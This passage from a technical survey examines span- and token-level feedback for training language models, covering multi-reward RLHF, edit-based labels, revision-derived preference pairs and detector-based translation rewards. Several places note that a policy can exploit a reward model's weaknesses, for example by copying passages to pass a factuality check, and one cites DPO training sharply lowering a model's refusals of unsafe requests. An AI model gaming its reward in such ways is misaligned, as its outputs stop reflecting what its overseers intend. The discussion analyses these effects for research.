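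DPO had the same annotations as the new method but used only their totals, so the result favors keeping the locations, although the two algorithms also differ. A closer control applied the unlikelihood loss to an entire translation if it contained any error. But a 30-token translation with a typical token probability of 0.7 has a joint probability of about 0.00002, so its unlikelihood loss is practically zero. Flawed translations therefore contributed almost nothing to training in that control, whereas the span method could still learn from their correct openings. Some of the benefit of locating errors may come from learning from the good text rather than from penalizing the bad text.

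### Three reward models for one answer

These translation experiments trained on text that was already marked. Reinforcement learning also requires scores for new text, so Wu and colleagues trained three reward models, each to score a different kind of error. Their 2023 experiments used T5-large and GPT-2 large as policies, which are small by current standards, with fewer than a billion parameters each.

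The main task was to answer an ambiguous factual question in a short paragraph, using supplied Wikipedia passages. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers and used it to answer the remaining questions. Annotators then marked the errors in one answer per question, producing about 2,850 annotated answers for training.

| Kind of error | Unit that gets a reward | Weight | Training examples | Accuracy |
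|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 | 15,438 sentence parts | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 | 5,011 sentences | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% |

The units differ in size because annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but usually agreed on whether a sentence or part of a sentence contained one. All three reward models started from Longformer, a language model that can read long inputs.

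The relevance and factuality reward models take input with a separator token before each unit, and predict at each separator whether the next unit contains an error. Both models receive the question and the answer, and the factuality model also receives the passages. Annotators did not check the facts in text already marked as irrelevant, so Wu and colleagues excluded sentences with only relevance errors from the factuality model's training. Otherwise the model would have learned to treat unchecked claims as true. They also discarded relevance marks shorter than five words, which were mostly the result of strict annotation.

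To train the completeness reward model, Wu and colleagues started from annotators' rewrites of each faulty answer. A program matched every part of a rewrite to the passage sentence it most resembled, and the matched sentences indicated what a complete answer should cover. The researchers then sampled four new answers to each question, scored how well each covered those sentences, and trained the model to prefer the more complete answer in each pair.

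During PPO training, the reward on token $t$ combines all three models:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score from reward model $k$ for unit $j$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $L_k$ is the number of units. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ is 1 on the unit's last token and 0 elsewhere. The final term is the KL penalty. The relevance and factuality scores are always +1 or −1, while the completeness score can be any number.

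In the answer "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics," both halves are relevant, so "Prizes" and "physics" each get +0.3. The sentence is false, so "physics" also gets −0.5, for a total of −0.2 before the completeness score. The factuality penalty would fall on "physics" wherever in the sentence the error was, so scoring facts by the sentence locates a mistake in a one-sentence answer no better than scoring the whole answer.

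### Testing density alone

Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without becoming toxic. The task has only one kind of error, and nobody marked any of the model's outputs. The scores came from Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human toxicity ratings. One version of the policy got a single reward for the whole continuation, and the other got a reward after each sentence for the change in toxicity.

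| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest toxicity score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, and a lower number suggests more fluent writing.

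This experiment isolates the effect of reward density well, because the same classifier supplied both rewards and, as the previous section showed, they rank the answers to any prompt identically. The main difference is when the reward arrives. The KL penalty also differed, at 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for the sentence-level one. Wu and colleagues found that a weaker penalty lowers toxicity at the cost of fluency, so the weaker penalty could explain some of the drop in toxicity, but it cannot explain why the sentence-level policy was also more fluent.

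The evidence for this result is limited, though. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, enough for only a few sentences, and the same classifier supplied the rewards and graded the results. Sentence-level rewards also required a separate classifier call for every sentence.

### Changing error types and density together

For question answering, Wu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary preference training, based on the same annotators' choices between whole answers.

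On 200 test questions, annotators rated the policy trained with three reward models better overall than the preference-trained policy in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as these 61 wins and 49 losses would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The difference in completeness is clearer, with 19.5% wins and 9.5% losses. Annotators also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the answers from the policy with three reward models. Preference training reduced factual errors too, but it led to more irrelevant or repetitive text than the policy produced before reinforcement learning.

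The automatic scores are consistent with the human ratings. The factuality model passed 81.6% of sentences from the policy trained with three rewards, 78.1% from the policy trained on preferences, and 74.9% from the policy before either kind of training. These scores are less trustworthy than the human ratings because one of the policies was trained directly against the model that graded it.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from locating the errors. The two methods also differ in reward density, in whether different kinds of error get separate scores, and in the quality of the reward models. The preference model predicted annotators' choices with only 57.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, while the completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. A run that used the same three reward models but placed their combined score on the last token would have isolated the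 effect of density. Without that run, the experiment is at least as much evidence for asking annotators specific questions about an answer as it is for rewarding parts of an answer.

### When the rewards compete

Rewards from separate models can conflict, which a single score would not show. Leaving material out can make an answer more relevant but less complete. In training, the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell first and then rose. Factuality improved throughout.

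The weights determine where this contest settles. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight for relevance:

| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevant parts | Sentences passed as factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

They present this as a way to suit different users, since some people want a short answer and others want background. A small change to one weight can also matter more than the choice of training method. Moving the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the factuality score by 4.4 points, while switching from preference training to the three rewards raised it by 3.5.

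Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance model, the policy wrote the long, copied answers described in the previous section. The completeness score nearly tripled, from 0.266 to 0.742, but the share of relevant parts halved. Without the factuality model, the policy answered briefly and directly, and the share of sentences that passed as factual fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. Removing the completeness model harmed the answers least. They became slightly shorter and left out more.

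The reward models' mistakes also affect what the policy learns. The factuality model was 77.8% accurate, but 68% of the training sentences contained no factual error, so always predicting "no error" would be about 68% accurate if the test data had a similar mix. Many of the factuality mistakes that Wu and colleagues sampled involved sentences that rephrased the passages instead of copying them, and a policy can respond to that weakness by copying. Almost all of the relevance model's mistakes were about background information, on which annotators' judgments can be hard to predict.

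Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than from the most accurate ones. They used the same data and the same three kinds of error, with T5 policies of three sizes, and the result held for all three kinds of error. They varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps, which gave factuality models with accuracies from 64% to 77%, for example. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policies overfit to the most accurate models.

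Other reward models, with accuracies between about 70% and 78%, graded these policies, so grading errors could explain some of the apparent paradox. Luck also accounts for part of the best policy's score in a large set of runs. Still, a reward model's accuracy on marked text is evidently a poor guide to how well it will train a policy.

### Feedback from engineers at work

Wu and colleagues picked 15 annotators after reviewing about 70 trial submissions, and they monitored the work throughout. They left open how to learn from the less tidy feedback that a model's users give. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one attempt to do this for coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit software over many steps.

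The training data came from conversations in which senior software engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. Another language model, Qwen-Plus, read each of their replies and labelled the assistant's preceding response as positive, neutral or negative, and nobody asked the engineers to mark anything. For example, it labelled a response negative when the engineer replied "Revert to the previous colors", and neutral when the engineer moved on to a new task.

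The Qwen Team prompted the labelling model to record the engineer's opinion rather than its own, to quote the words that showed it, and to choose neutral when in doubt. This produced 535,737 labels across 125,528 conversations. Of the labels after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since people rarely praise code that works. The labelling model also rated 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations as reasonable, but this is the model's own assessment of the data, not an independent check.

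Each of these spans is the assistant's entire response to a request, which may include dozens of commands and edits, so it is much longer than a marked word or sentence. The labels can also leave out praise. If an engineer writes that the formatting is fine but the sorting is wrong, the rules label the whole response negative, including the formatting.

The simpler of the two training methods is a weighted version of ordinary fine-tuning:

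$$-\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(p_t) \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $p_t$ is now the label on token $t$, and the weight is 1.2 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and 0.8 for negative. This is the loss from Petrushkov and colleagues with milder weights, and the mildness proved important. Averaged over three sets of coding problems, plain fine-tuning solved 41.8% and the weighted version 44.4%. Lowering the negative weight to 0.5 reduced the score to 35.1%, and a weight of 0 gave 37.2%.

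In the translation experiment, giving everything outside the matching chunk a weight of 0 had helped. The size of the spans may explain the difference, because ignoring a few wrong words discards little of value, while ignoring a rejected response to a programming request discards much competent work.

However small, a positive weight still teaches the model to imitate the rejected response. The other method pushes away from it, using a span-level form of Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. For each span $S$, it calculates how much more likely the span has become since training began:

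$$r_\theta(x, S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and compares this with $z$, a running average over recent spans. The loss is

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z)\big) & \text{if } S \text{ is positive} \\ -\lambda_l\, \sigma\big(-\beta(r_\theta - z)\big) & \text{if } S \text{ is negative} \end{cases}$$

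Training therefore raises positive spans above the average and lowers negative ones below it. Neutral text gets the ordinary fine-tuning loss. As with the unlikelihood loss, the gradient shrinks once a negative span is well below the average. In this loss, $\beta$ sets how quickly it shrinks, and 0.01 worked best. At that value, the gradient falls to half its maximum when $r_\theta$ is about 176 below $z$. A 2,000-token response reaches that point when each token is only about 8% less likely. The loss treats the log-probability of every token in the span alike, so it cannot single out the command that broke the program.

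Span-level KTO had the best score on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it fixed 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain fine-tuning and about 55% for the weighted version. On Aone-bench, the company's internal benchmark, it scored 28.1%, nearly double the 14.8% for plain fine-tuning. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the software around it, the weighted version scored 67.0%, almost as high as span-level KTO's 67.4%, and plain fine-tuning scored 62.3%.

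These are large gains from feedback that people gave while working. They show that learning from rejected responses as negative examples helps, but not how much the location of the feedback contributed. To measure that, *The Verification Horizon* would need a run of KTO with one label for each whole conversation. The nearest comparison, plain fine-tuning without the conversations that ended in failure or abandonment, brought no significant gain, but it only removed bad examples and did not train the model to avoid them.

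The Qwen Team also had a model grade the agents' conduct on SWE-bench Verified, using the same six categories of complaint as the labels. On solved problems, span-level KTO raised the scores by at most 6.8% over plain fine-tuning. On unsolved problems, it raised the efficiency score by 34.5% and the communication score by 26.5%, as the agent made fewer pointless retries and explained more clearly where it was stuck.

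## Experiments that read the marks off a revision

People who work with a model's text often correct it for their own purposes, and a program can turn each correction into token labels, so no one has to mark the errors by hand. A revision also contains the words that the answer should have had, which an error mark does not.

### From two versions to token weights

The usual way to compare an answer with its revision is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Calculating it also aligns the two texts. For the Curie sentence and its correction the distance is five, because "one" replaces "both" and four words join the end:

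| | Marie … Prizes, | both/one | in | physics | and | one | in | chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | none | substituted | none | none | added | added | added | added |
| Weight in the original | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | | | | |
| Weight in the revision | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The weights here follow FIGA, a 2023 method that gives +1 to a word the revision introduced, −0.5 to a word it removed or replaced, and 0 to a word it kept. Training can now teach the missing fact, since "chemistry" gets credit in a sentence where it belongs, but "and" gets the same credit. If the alignment includes the end token, that token counts as kept and gets 0, even though the original ended too soon.

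Another editor might write "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry", which is just as accurate. The alignment then deletes "two" and "both" and adds "and chemistry", so "two" gets a penalty even though Curie did win two prizes. Labels become less reliable when the editor changes words that were already correct, so several of the methods below ask the reviser to change as little as possible.

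### Clinicians' corrections

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used real edits from a company whose software turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Doctors and scribes had corrected 215 of these notes in the course of their work, without instructions from the researchers. The paper's method, SALT, trains the model to imitate the edited note and the words of the original that the editors kept, and applies a token-by-token unlikelihood loss to the words they removed.

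SALT scored 58.4 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the edited notes, compared with 57.8 for plain fine-tuning on those notes. The 95% intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the labels help. Training only on the original notes and penalizing the words that editors had deleted reduced the use of those words by 17% relative to plain fine-tuning. It also reduced the use of words that editors had added by 18%, so the penalty did not teach the model to use the editors' wording.

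In a separate test with GPT-2, SALT reached a ROUGE-1 of 39.4, compared with 38.1 for plain fine-tuning and at most 37.9 for DPO. Yao and colleagues attribute DPO's low score to the similarity of the two versions, since editors had changed only about 6% of the tokens. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), on clinical summaries, also argues that DPO rewards many tokens in the preferred version while penalizing the same tokens in the other. The reward and penalty cancel where the two versions open identically, as in the Curie pair. After the first edit they cancel only in part, because the same word follows different text in each version.

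### FIGA and the value of the penalty

Guo, Zhao and colleagues introduced FIGA in the 2023 paper *Beyond Imitation*, which shares its main title with the 2025 paper on reward shaping. They had a language model do the revising. Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, answered prompts that already had reference answers in existing datasets. A reward model scored both answers. The researchers kept a prompt only if Alpaca's answer scored below 1, the reference scored above 3, and the scores differed by at least 3.5.

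For each remaining prompt, ChatGPT first picked the main fault in Alpaca's answer: inaccuracy, missing detail, poor structure or something else. It then revised the answer, using the reference as a guide, with instructions to change as little as possible. This produced 17,333 pairs for an estimated $21. Even with those instructions, the revisions averaged 39 edits, though turning Alpaca's answers into the references would have taken 76. The average reward rose from −1.07 to 1.78, still well below the references' 3.94.

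FIGA has two weighting functions, one for the revision $\tilde{y}$ and one for the original $\hat{y}$:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \alpha\, n_t + \gamma\,(1 - n_t), \qquad \hat{r}_t = \beta\, d_t$$

Here $n_t$ is 1 for a token the reviser added and 0 for one that was already there, while $d_t$ is 1 for a token the reviser deleted and 0 for one that stayed. A substitution deletes one token and adds another.

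The loss imitates the tokens that the reviser put in and pushes away from those that the reviser took out:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \tilde{r}_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t}) + \sum_t \hat{r}_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

The main version uses $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$. (Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights, not the KL strength and the discount factor.) It also proved essential that FIGA penalizes a removed token only if its negative log-probability is below 0.6, which means the model gave it a probability above about 55%. A policy that writes "both" half the time would get no penalty for it and would learn only from the words in the revision.

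Guo and colleagues averaged seven scores for each model. The last column leaves out TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

| Training | Average | TruthfulQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 31.7 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 31.1 | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| PPO with about 85,000 prompts | 33.1 | 36.7 | 32.6 |
| FIGA | 34.9 | 42.0 | 33.7 |
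| FIGA without any penalty | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.7 |
| FIGA, penalty on every removed token | 28.1 | 24.0 | 28.8 |
| FIGA, some weight on unchanged words | 33.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| FIGA with references in place of revisions | 31.1 | 26.7 | 31.8 |

FIGA beats plain fine-tuning by 3.8 points, but nearly three quarters of that gap comes from TruthfulQA. Removing the penalty on words that the revision deleted lowers FIGA's score by only 0.7 points, all of it on TruthfulQA. Most of the gain therefore comes from imitating the words that the revision added.

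Penalizing every removed token left the model worse than before training, probably for two reasons. Many removed words were not mistakes, like "two" in the second correction of the Curie sentence. The loss also pushes hardest on tokens that are already improbable, as the −0.5 weights did in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment. A run that penalized only the improbable tokens averaged 29.3, which fits this explanation.

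Giving the unchanged words a weight of 0.3 lowered the average by 1.9 points, which suggests that concentrating on the edits helps. But no run imitated every word of the revisions equally, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing which words were added and how much from having revisions at all. When reference answers replaced the revisions, the same weighting did no better than plain fine-tuning.

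FIGA also did badly in a later test, reported in a 2024 paper that shares two authors with the FIGA paper. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.9% to 54.9% and of a 13-billion-parameter model from 64.7% to 55.2%.

### Scoring new answers

FIGA learns from a fixed set of pairs and cannot score a new answer until someone revises it. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with RLMEC, which trains a second model to do the revising. Claude 2, then a strong model, found the first wrong step in many faulty solutions and corrected each solution with few changes. The second model learned to imitate these corrections, and its token probabilities served as the rewards.

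Given the question, the correct solution and the policy's answer, the rewriter assigns a probability to each token in the answer. It gives a low probability to a token that it would replace. RLMEC subtracts 0.5 and clips the result:

$$r_t = \text{clip}\big(P_{\text{rewriter}}(y_t) - 0.5,\; a,\; b\big)$$

The limits $a$ and $b$ are −0.1 and 0 for a wrong answer, and 0 and 0.5 for a right one. If the rewriter gave "both" a probability of 0.05 and "physics" 0.9, "both" would get a reward of −0.1 and "physics" 0. The update uses own-token weighting, so an early choice is not penalized for a later error. An extra loss trains the policy to imitate the rewritten solution, with more weight on the edited tokens.

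RLMEC raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 58.9% to 62.1% on question answering and from 37.0% to 38.2% on mathematics. Fine-tuning on the policy's own correct answers together with the rewriter's corrections gave 60.9% and 38.1%, so for mathematics the token rewards added almost nothing. Removing parts of the method from the larger model points the same way:

| Training (13 billion parameters) | ECQA | ARC | GSM8k | MMLU mathematics |
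|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Without token-level scores | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Imitation of the rewrites only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

ECQA and ARC are question-answering tests, and GSM8k consists of grade-school mathematics problems. The token scores improve results by less than a point where they help, and they slightly lower the result on GSM8k. Without the imitation loss, the policy solves almost no mathematics problems. As with FIGA, the policy learns mostly from the corrected text.

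The rewriter also needs the correct solution as input, which limits RLMEC to questions that have one. *TLCR* (2024) removed this requirement. It had GPT-4 revise the rejected answers in a preference dataset, using the chosen answers as a guide, and then used edit distance to label the tokens as positive, negative or neutral. It then trained a classifier to estimate, from the prompt and the text so far, the probability $D_t$ that a token is positive, with 0.5 as the target for neutral tokens. During PPO, each token gets the reward $2D_t - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 1.

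This experiment has a control that the others lack. One policy trained with an ordinary reward model, which had learned to prefer each revision to its original as a whole. Both policies thus drew on the same revisions, but only one had token labels. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 10 on 80 questions:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.90 |
| PPO, one score per answer, from the revisions | 4.21 |
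| FIGA | 4.35 |
| PPO, one score per answer, from the human preferences | 4.68 |
| PPO, token rewards of −1, 0 or +1 | 4.89 |
| PPO, graded token rewards | 5.04 |

The difference between 4.21 and 5.04 strongly supports the labels but overstates their value, because a whole-answer reward model learns poorly from pairs that differ in only a few words. The one trained on such pairs scored lower than the one trained on human preferences. Token rewards score 0.36 higher than the better whole-answer model. People agreed with this ranking when they compared answers from four models, choosing the policy with graded token rewards 45% of the time.

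*TLCR* also confirms the expected effect of rewards on length. The policy wrote longer answers to collect more positive tokens when negative rewards were removed, and shorter ones when positive rewards were removed. The classifier agreed with labels from GPT-4's revisions 81% of the time, though some of those labels reflect style. The classifier gave a negative score to "samoosa", a standard South African spelling of "samosa".

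### Corrections as preference pairs

An original and its revision also form a preference pair, which DPO can use without token rewards. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) combined this with labels for the edits. Its models describe images and often mention objects that are not there. Human annotators corrected these mistakes directly in about 1,400 answers, averaging 2.65 corrected segments per answer.

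RLHF-V replaces the log-probability of an answer in DPO with a weighted average, in which corrected segments count five times as much as unchanged ones:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + 5 \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. This weighting raises the share of "both" in the false Curie sentence from one ninth to five thirteenths. But dividing by $N$ also means that the six opening words no longer cancel, because each counts for 1/13 in the original and 1/33 in the longer revision. As a result, training slightly lowers the probability of a true opening. The problem disappears when a correction is as long as the text it replaces.

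Annotators found errors in 74.7% of the starting model's answers to 146 test items. Fine-tuning on an existing set of questions about images reduced this to 65.1%, plain DPO on the corrections to 57.5%, and weighted DPO to 55.5%. Weighted DPO produced about three fewer answers with errors than plain DPO, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Weighting reduced errors about position, increased errors about number, and made no difference to errors about objects.

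The corrections themselves were more clearly useful. After training on only 200 of them, the model made about as few errors as it did after training on 2,200 ordinary rankings. The rankings came from a different project, so differences in annotation quality may partly explain this result.

Later work put more effort into choosing the loss than into weighting the edits, because near-identical pairs can make DPO fail. DPO trains a model only to widen the gap in likelihood between two answers, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other responses, its refusal rate fell from 74.4%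 to 33.4%.

The risk increases when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar. Overlap in wording alone did not identify the harmful pairs, so a small edit distance is a reason for caution but not a reliable warning. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) also points out that the policy samples both answers in an ordinary pair, whereas in a revision pair it samples one and an editor writes the other. Training may therefore favor text that the policy would rarely produce.

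Revisions can still be good training data despite these problems. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a dataset of pairs that a language model made by revising answers brought the largest improvement of the four preference datasets tested. The paper also introduced anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of losses that gives developers more control over whether each answer becomes more or less likely.

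### Rewriting one marked span at a time

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) combines human marks with automatic revision. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered demanding questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Annotators highlighted spans they liked or disliked and ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy". This took only slightly longer than ranking two answers. They marked 1,303 disliked spans in 277 answers, and 145 liked ones.

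The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked spans from left to right, one at a time, with the annotator's reasons in its prompt. It could change nearby words to keep the text coherent, and a program discarded any sequence in which a step made several separate edits. An answer with four disliked spans has five versions, $a^0$ to $a^4$, and each adjacent pair becomes a preference pair with the later version as the winner. The span labels shape these pairs by determining what the model rewrites, and are never converted into numbers.

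Human judges compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The results are Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often judges prefer one model's answers to the other's. Each interval is for the difference between a model's rating and the stepwise model's, not the rating itself.

| Training | Pairs | Human Elo | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
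| Fine-tuning on the final rewrites | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to the same number | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – |

The stepwise model leads the model trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time, with an interval of 51% to 81%. Its 22-point lead over the model trained on full rewrites, equivalent to winning 53% of the time, is not significant. GPT-4, judging more prompts, also rated those two models close together, at 1629 and 1617, and the model trained on ordinary comparisons much lower, at 1376.

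The comparison with ordinary preferences is not entirely fair. The model trained on ordinary preferences started from the original Llama, whereas the models trained on edits started from a version already fine-tuned on the final rewrites. That version was no better than the original on its own, but it may have been a better starting point. The losses also differed. CH-Wang and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best loss for each kind of pair, and selected DPO for ordinary comparisons and a version of APO for all the edits. With DPO, training on stepwise pairs sometimes collapsed.

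Imitating the rewrites didn't help here, although imitation was the most valuable part of FIGA and RLMEC. This may be because of who wrote the revisions. ChatGPT and Claude 2 were stronger than the models that learned from them and had the correct answers, so their revisions contained knowledge that the smaller models lacked. Here, Llama rewrote its own text, and 277 examples are few to imitate. Training on the contrast between versions was a more effective way to teach the annotators' judgment.

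Some of the improvement might come from having Llama revise its answers at all, rather than from the human marks. Separating the two would require a further run in which Llama revised without the marks, which CH-Wang and colleagues leave for later work.

### Edits without reasons

A doctor who changes "takes one aspirin daily" to "doesn't want to take aspirin" is correcting a fact, while one who changes "chest pain" to "reports chest pain" may just prefer fuller notes. Edit distance labels both changes the same way. Yao and colleagues want to separate them so that corrections improve the model for everyone and preferences affect only that doctor's version. RLHF-V avoids much of the problem by asking annotators to correct only false statements about the image.

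Larger rewrites make the labels worse. When Yao and colleagues treated independently written reference summaries as if they were edits, the share of changed tokens rose from 6% to 46%. They had to ignore isolated changes and discard about a fifth of the data to bring the share down to 19%.

Guo and colleagues had ChatGPT rate how much each word improved the answer, and used the ratings in place of edit distance. The average fell from 34.2 to 31.4. Neither version penalized removed words. ChatGPT in 2023 was a weak judge by current standards, so a newer model might well do better.

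Stepwise rewriting separates the edits, and the annotator's reasons guide each one. But each pair of versions still records only that the later one is supposed to be better, not by how much. The later version may be worse, since an answer with half its faults rewritten can be inconsistent in style or purpose. A judge could score every intermediate version to find out which edits helped, but this would take a separate judgment for each edit.

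## Experiments in which an automatic detector marks the errors

An automatic detector can mark every answer that a policy writes during training, without an annotator or editor. But training then favors whatever text the detector passes, whether or not a reader would agree that it has no errors.

### From error severity to token rewards

Researchers often record translation errors with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that gives each marked span an error type and a severity. The usual weights are −1 for a minor error, −5 for a major one and −25 for a critical one. xCOMET is a neural network that takes the source text, a translation and optionally a human reference, and predicts these error spans and their severities, along with a score for the whole sentence.

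Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, turned xCOMET's spans into token rewards. They replaced the usual weights with a severity map of their own:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{no error} \\ 4 & \text{minor error} \\ 2 & \text{major error} \\ 1 & \text{critical error} \end{cases}$$

xCOMET and the translation model split text into different tokens, so the rewards have to pass through whole words. Every token of a word gets that word's reward. If xCOMET marks "disguise" in the earlier example as a major error, both "dis" and "guise" get 2. A word that splits into three tokens also counts three times.

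On this map even a critical error receives a positive reward. This makes no difference on average with own-token weighting, because subtracting 8 from every reward turns the map into 0, −4, −6 and −7 and leaves the expected update unchanged. It does matter with returns, because each extra word adds to the total, so longer translations receive more reward. PPO's clipping, which Ramos and colleagues credit with limiting this bias, restricts how far one update can move a token's probability but does not limit the total reward for a long translation.

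They trained three models: NLLB, a dedicated translation model, and two language models, Tower and Gemma. Each had first learned from human translations. The table shows Tower's results from English into German. COMET22, BLEURT and CometKiwi are neural metrics, while chrF is similar to BLEU but compares characters instead of words.

| Reward | BLEU | chrF | COMET22 | xCOMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
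|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 45.1 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 67.3 |
| BLEU, per sentence | 46.1 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 89.2 | 70.0 | 68.2 |
| BLEU, per token | 46.1 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 89.2 | 70.1 | 68.3 |
| xCOMET's sentence score | 45.6 | 64.1 | 72.7 | 90.5 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| xCOMET's spans, averaged per sentence | 45.6 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 90.2 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| xCOMET's spans, per token | 46.9 | 65.6 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 71.8 | 71.2 |

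The last two rows are the closest comparison, because both rewards come from xCOMET's spans and only one keeps their positions. Keeping the positions raised COMET22 by 2.3 points for Tower, 1.0 for NLLB and 0.7 for Gemma. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a sum over tokens rewards length, unlike an average over the sentence. The two BLEU rows are nearly identical, so spreading a reward over the sentence made little difference by itself when the reward only measured word overlap.

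Much depends on the severity map. Ramos and colleagues compared five maps on English-to-French translation with NLLB:

| Correct, minor, major, critical | BLEU | COMET22 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 45.6 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 46.6 | 87.2 | 92.2 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 45.9 | 85.9 | 91.3 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 (standard MQM) | 45.7 | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 45.4 | 85.9 | 90.9 |
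| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 41.5 | 82.2 | 84.6 |

Only the first map clearly improved on fine-tuning. Ramos and colleagues attribute its success to gradual steps between severities, but −1, −2, −4, −8 also has gradual steps and gained almost nothing. The first map also rewards correct words and puts its largest gap between correct text and minor errors. The map 25, 5, 1, 0 does both too, but it left the model worse than before any fine-tuning. The experiment shows that the choice of numbers matters, but not which property of them matters. The main English–French comparison uses these same test scores, so token-level training benefited there from using the best of five maps.

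The gain also depended on the algorithm. With REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method that here weighted each token by its own reward, token-level spans beat averaged spans by only 0.2 COMET22 points. With PPO, which also counts later rewards, the gap was 1.1 points.

### Does a higher metric score mean a better translation?

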